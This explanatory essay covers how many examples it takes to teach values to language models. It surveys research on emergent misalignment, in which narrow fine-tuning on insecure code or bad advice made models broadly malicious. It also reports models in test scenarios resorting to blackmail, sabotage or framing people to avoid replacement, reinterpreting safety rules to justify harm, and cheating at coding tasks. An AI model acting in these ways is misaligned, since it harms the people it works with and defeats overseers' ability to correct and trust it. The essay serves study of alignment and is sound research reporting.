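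A learner's preferences can reduce the number of examples it needs from infinitely many to one. Suppose every dose of a drug up to some cut-off is safe, and the cut-off can be any number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. To identify it exactly, a classical teacher has to show infinitely many unsafe doses that get ever closer to it, because any gap would leave room for a higher cut-off. A learner that prefers lower cut-offs needs only one example, the highest safe dose, but one that prefers higher cut-offs still needs infinitely many.

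A ranking can also make one rule easy to teach but leave another needing many examples. The assistant with 20 yes/no features needed 1,048,576 refusals to learn to decline everything. If it favours whichever rule accepts the fewest proposals, it declines everything from the start. But teaching it to accept everything then takes all 1,048,576 combinations, because that rule ranks last and the assistant would keep declining any combination the teacher left out.

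### Pointing to a concept or supplying it

A language model's preferences come mostly from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and not from a ranking agreed with a teacher in advance. People praise, blame, excuse and advise one another throughout that text, so the model picks up a good deal of human moral judgement before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen data set.

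Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, give some evidence that different models learn similar relationships between values from text. They took 66 values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave, and measured how similar each pair of values was inside models from two other families. The patterns of similarity matched closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between models. Models that agree with one another could still differ from people.

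A teacher can point to a place on such a map with very little data, but drawing the map takes much more. A comment in the discussion of *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* points out that a single number can't explain elephants to an alien. A follow-up comment suggests that a model's concept of goodness lies in the many weights that its "goodness" direction activates, while the direction is only a scale. If so, a few examples might move a model along the scale, but they couldn't build the concept of goodness.

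Suppose each example doubles the odds of the right concept against all its rivals combined. A model that starts by giving that concept a probability of one in eight will give it more than 99% after ten examples. A model that starts with 2³⁰⁰⁰ equally likely concepts needs 3,000 examples just to reach even odds. The counting bound allows the shorter list of examples only because pretraining has already supplied most of the bits needed to identify the concept.

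In 2023 Anthropic tested how briefly human values could be specified to a model. Its method, Constitutional AI, trains a model on feedback that an AI system gives according to written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that the researchers replaced a detailed list of principles with a single one, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was quite well aligned and detected harmfulness better than a model that had learned from human feedback, although more specific principles gave finer control. Such a short principle doesn't explain what is good for humanity, so it could work only because the model had already learned a great deal about that.

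### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When they changed the requests to ask for flawed code for a security course and kept the same code in the answers, the effect largely disappeared.

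*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Training on incorrect answers in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

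At least two patterns fit a data set of bad advice about cars: "give bad advice about cars" and "give harmful advice". Because all the examples are about cars, they can't rule out either pattern. Which one the model learns therefore depends on its own tendencies, and here these moved it at least part of the way towards the broader pattern.

Wang and colleagues trace those preferences to pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, and found a feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. In their account, the model had learned many characters from text, and amplifying an unpleasant one made the bad answers in the training data more likely.

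Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where the model receives a score for each of its answers instead of written answers to copy. A score carries much less information than a full answer. They infer that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because training only has to select something the model already represents.

The effect is less regular than the first experiments suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It also appeared late in training. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the coding task after about 1,000 examples, with no significant change in its broader behaviour. It became misaligned only with further training on the same kind of data.

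In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets. The average shift, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible conduct), ranged from 0.001 in one model to 0.565 in another, with no clear relation to model size. The least affected model may have shifted so little because the fine-tuning method barely reached the parts that matter. The kind of misconduct also varied. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment on a standard set of eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

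Researchers disagree about what spreads when fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful behaviour makes it broadly misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied one model with 14 billion parameters and found that, before any harmful fine-tuning, it already had a small set of internal directions that separate reckless speakers from careful ones. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that blocking can separate that behaviour from the broader misalignment.

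Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question's representation in the original model lay from the centre of the training data. After fine-tuning, the model gave less evil answers to questions that lay further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They also found that training data written as code produced roughly half as much misalignment on average as data with the same content written as advice.

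On either account, the model's state before fine-tuning largely determines what it learns. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which test questions would later draw misaligned answers. They tried various training schedules, but none convincingly produced a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Stopping early, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, usually makes the fit slightly worse.

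If training selects a whole character, a few good examples in one field could improve the model's behavior in every field. If the effect of training instead weakens as situations become less like the training data, teaching values requires examples similar to every kind of situation that matters.

### Teaching good conduct with small data sets

The hope that a little fine-tuning is enough predates these experiments. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues reported that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant. They proposed what became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *An Emergent Mirage* as the claim that alignment mainly teaches a model which output formats to use and does little to change how it makes decisions. "Alignment" here mostly meant answering requests well. Later work showed that clever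 prompts or a little harmful fine-tuning could undo the resulting good behaviour.

Some of the smallest example counts since then come from correcting misaligned models. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and removed nearly all of its misalignment by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on a similar number of correct answers about health left only 0.5% of the model's answers misaligned, even though the misalignment had come from code. The model could evidently still return easily to being a helpful assistant, so it needed to learn little from these examples.

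Such a count can be misleading. Rao and colleagues alternately trained a smaller model on risky and safe financial advice, and at first 40 safe examples seemed enough to undo the effect of the risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The 40 examples had apparently taught the model about answer length as well as prudent advice.

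In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of teaching good conduct directly. They put Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, into fictional situations where it could protect itself or reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
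| None | none | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the assistant behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice data were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on them still worked as well as training on a data set 28 times as large, and the resulting model did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. This result depended on the quality of the responses. In the last step of making the data, a model rewrote every response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and without this step misconduct was 19%.

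Three million tokens is still more than two million words, which is more than anyone would write by hand to explain their values. The experiment shows that a long document and a capable model can produce efficient training data, but it doesn't estimate how few examples a person would need to provide.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found similar transfer with reinforcement learning. They replaced 5% of the usual training data with realistic conversations in which they rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the result with a model trained with the same amount of computing on only the usual data. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

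In a stricter test, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where 1 is the best score, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is good evidence that good conduct can generalize from narrow training, as bad conduct can, but the coding score shows that much misconduct can remain. Also, 5% of a large training run can contain many examples.

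Later training can also weaken what a model has learned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked compassion for animals to good outcomes. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers about similar themes. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so format wasn't the only difference. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 further training examples on unrelated subjects. A value that takes little data to teach may therefore need to be taught again after later training.

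### Knowing what people value and acting on it

In the work on demonstrations, the learner adopts whatever reward it infers, but a language model can represent what people value, and even explain it well, without acting on it.

In one test described by Kutasov and colleagues, for example, a model noted that using an employee's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then argued that its goal of serving American interests justified doing so. More information about what people think of blackmail wouldn't have helped. Claude Sonnet 4 also learned to behave better from advice data that it had written and revised itself. It could already give good moral advice when given the constitution, and training made it act accordingly more often.

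In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained knowledge and conduct in separate stages. They first trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about a specification for the models' behaviour and the reasons behind it, then on demonstrations of good conduct in simple conversations. In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent, encountered evidence that it might be replaced, and had the opportunity to prevent this by doing harm. The two stages together reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone produced a reduction nearly as large.

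After training on the documents, the first of these models needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a similar result. That reduction depended on the 41 million tokens of documents, which a count of demonstrations leaves out. In the second model, extensive training on demonstrations that included written reasoning eventually worked as well without the documents, so the documents may matter less when demonstrations are plentiful.

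Knowing a rule can even help a model evade it. With a specification that contained only rules, one model reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, while explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

Knowledge and conduct are related, though. Among the experimental models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about the constitution, those that recalled it better also tended to resort to blackmail less. But even after training on good examples, the models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The researchers suggest that the models hadn't fully taken on the character whose values they had learned to describe.

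### The same examples, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* also shows, in a small experiment, how much the learner's starting point matters. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical chats in which an assistant stated preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

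The chats fit both values, and also fit a mere liking for certain cheeses. In the terms of preference-based teaching, the documents changed each copy's ranking, and each copy then learned the highest-ranked value that fit the chats. Nobody could have told which value either copy would learn from the fine-tuning data alone. Likewise, a few demonstrations of good conduct may teach a pretrained model the intended value because the model ranks it above the others that fit, but the same demonstrations could teach a different value to a model with a different ranking.

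None of the experiments with language models measures a teaching dimension. To do that, researchers would have to define the family of patterns the model could learn and find the smallest set of examples that only the intended pattern fits. For the preference-based version, they would also have to know how the model ranks those patterns. The researchers instead chose data sets of a practical size and measured average behaviour on a limited number of tests. Many unintended patterns could produce the same scores.

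When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial situations similar to the company's tests, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from the training data, though, it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations close to a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

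A teacher would therefore like to know in advance which pattern a model will favour. Liu and colleagues tested how well anyone can predict this. They trained models on one value at a time, using 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers for each of 49 values. Separately, they trained models on 5,000 example answers for each of 66 values. They then measured how much training on each value changed the model's behaviour on the others, in about 11,000 situations where two values conflict.

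The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted the spillover between them, with a rank correlation of 0.05, so two values that sound alike needn't improve together. Measurements of the model's internal activity did better, with a correlation of up to 0.45. The maximum possible for any such measure of similarity was about 0.89. The theorems assume a teacher who knows the learner's ranking exactly, but the best of these methods gives a real teacher only a rough indication of it.
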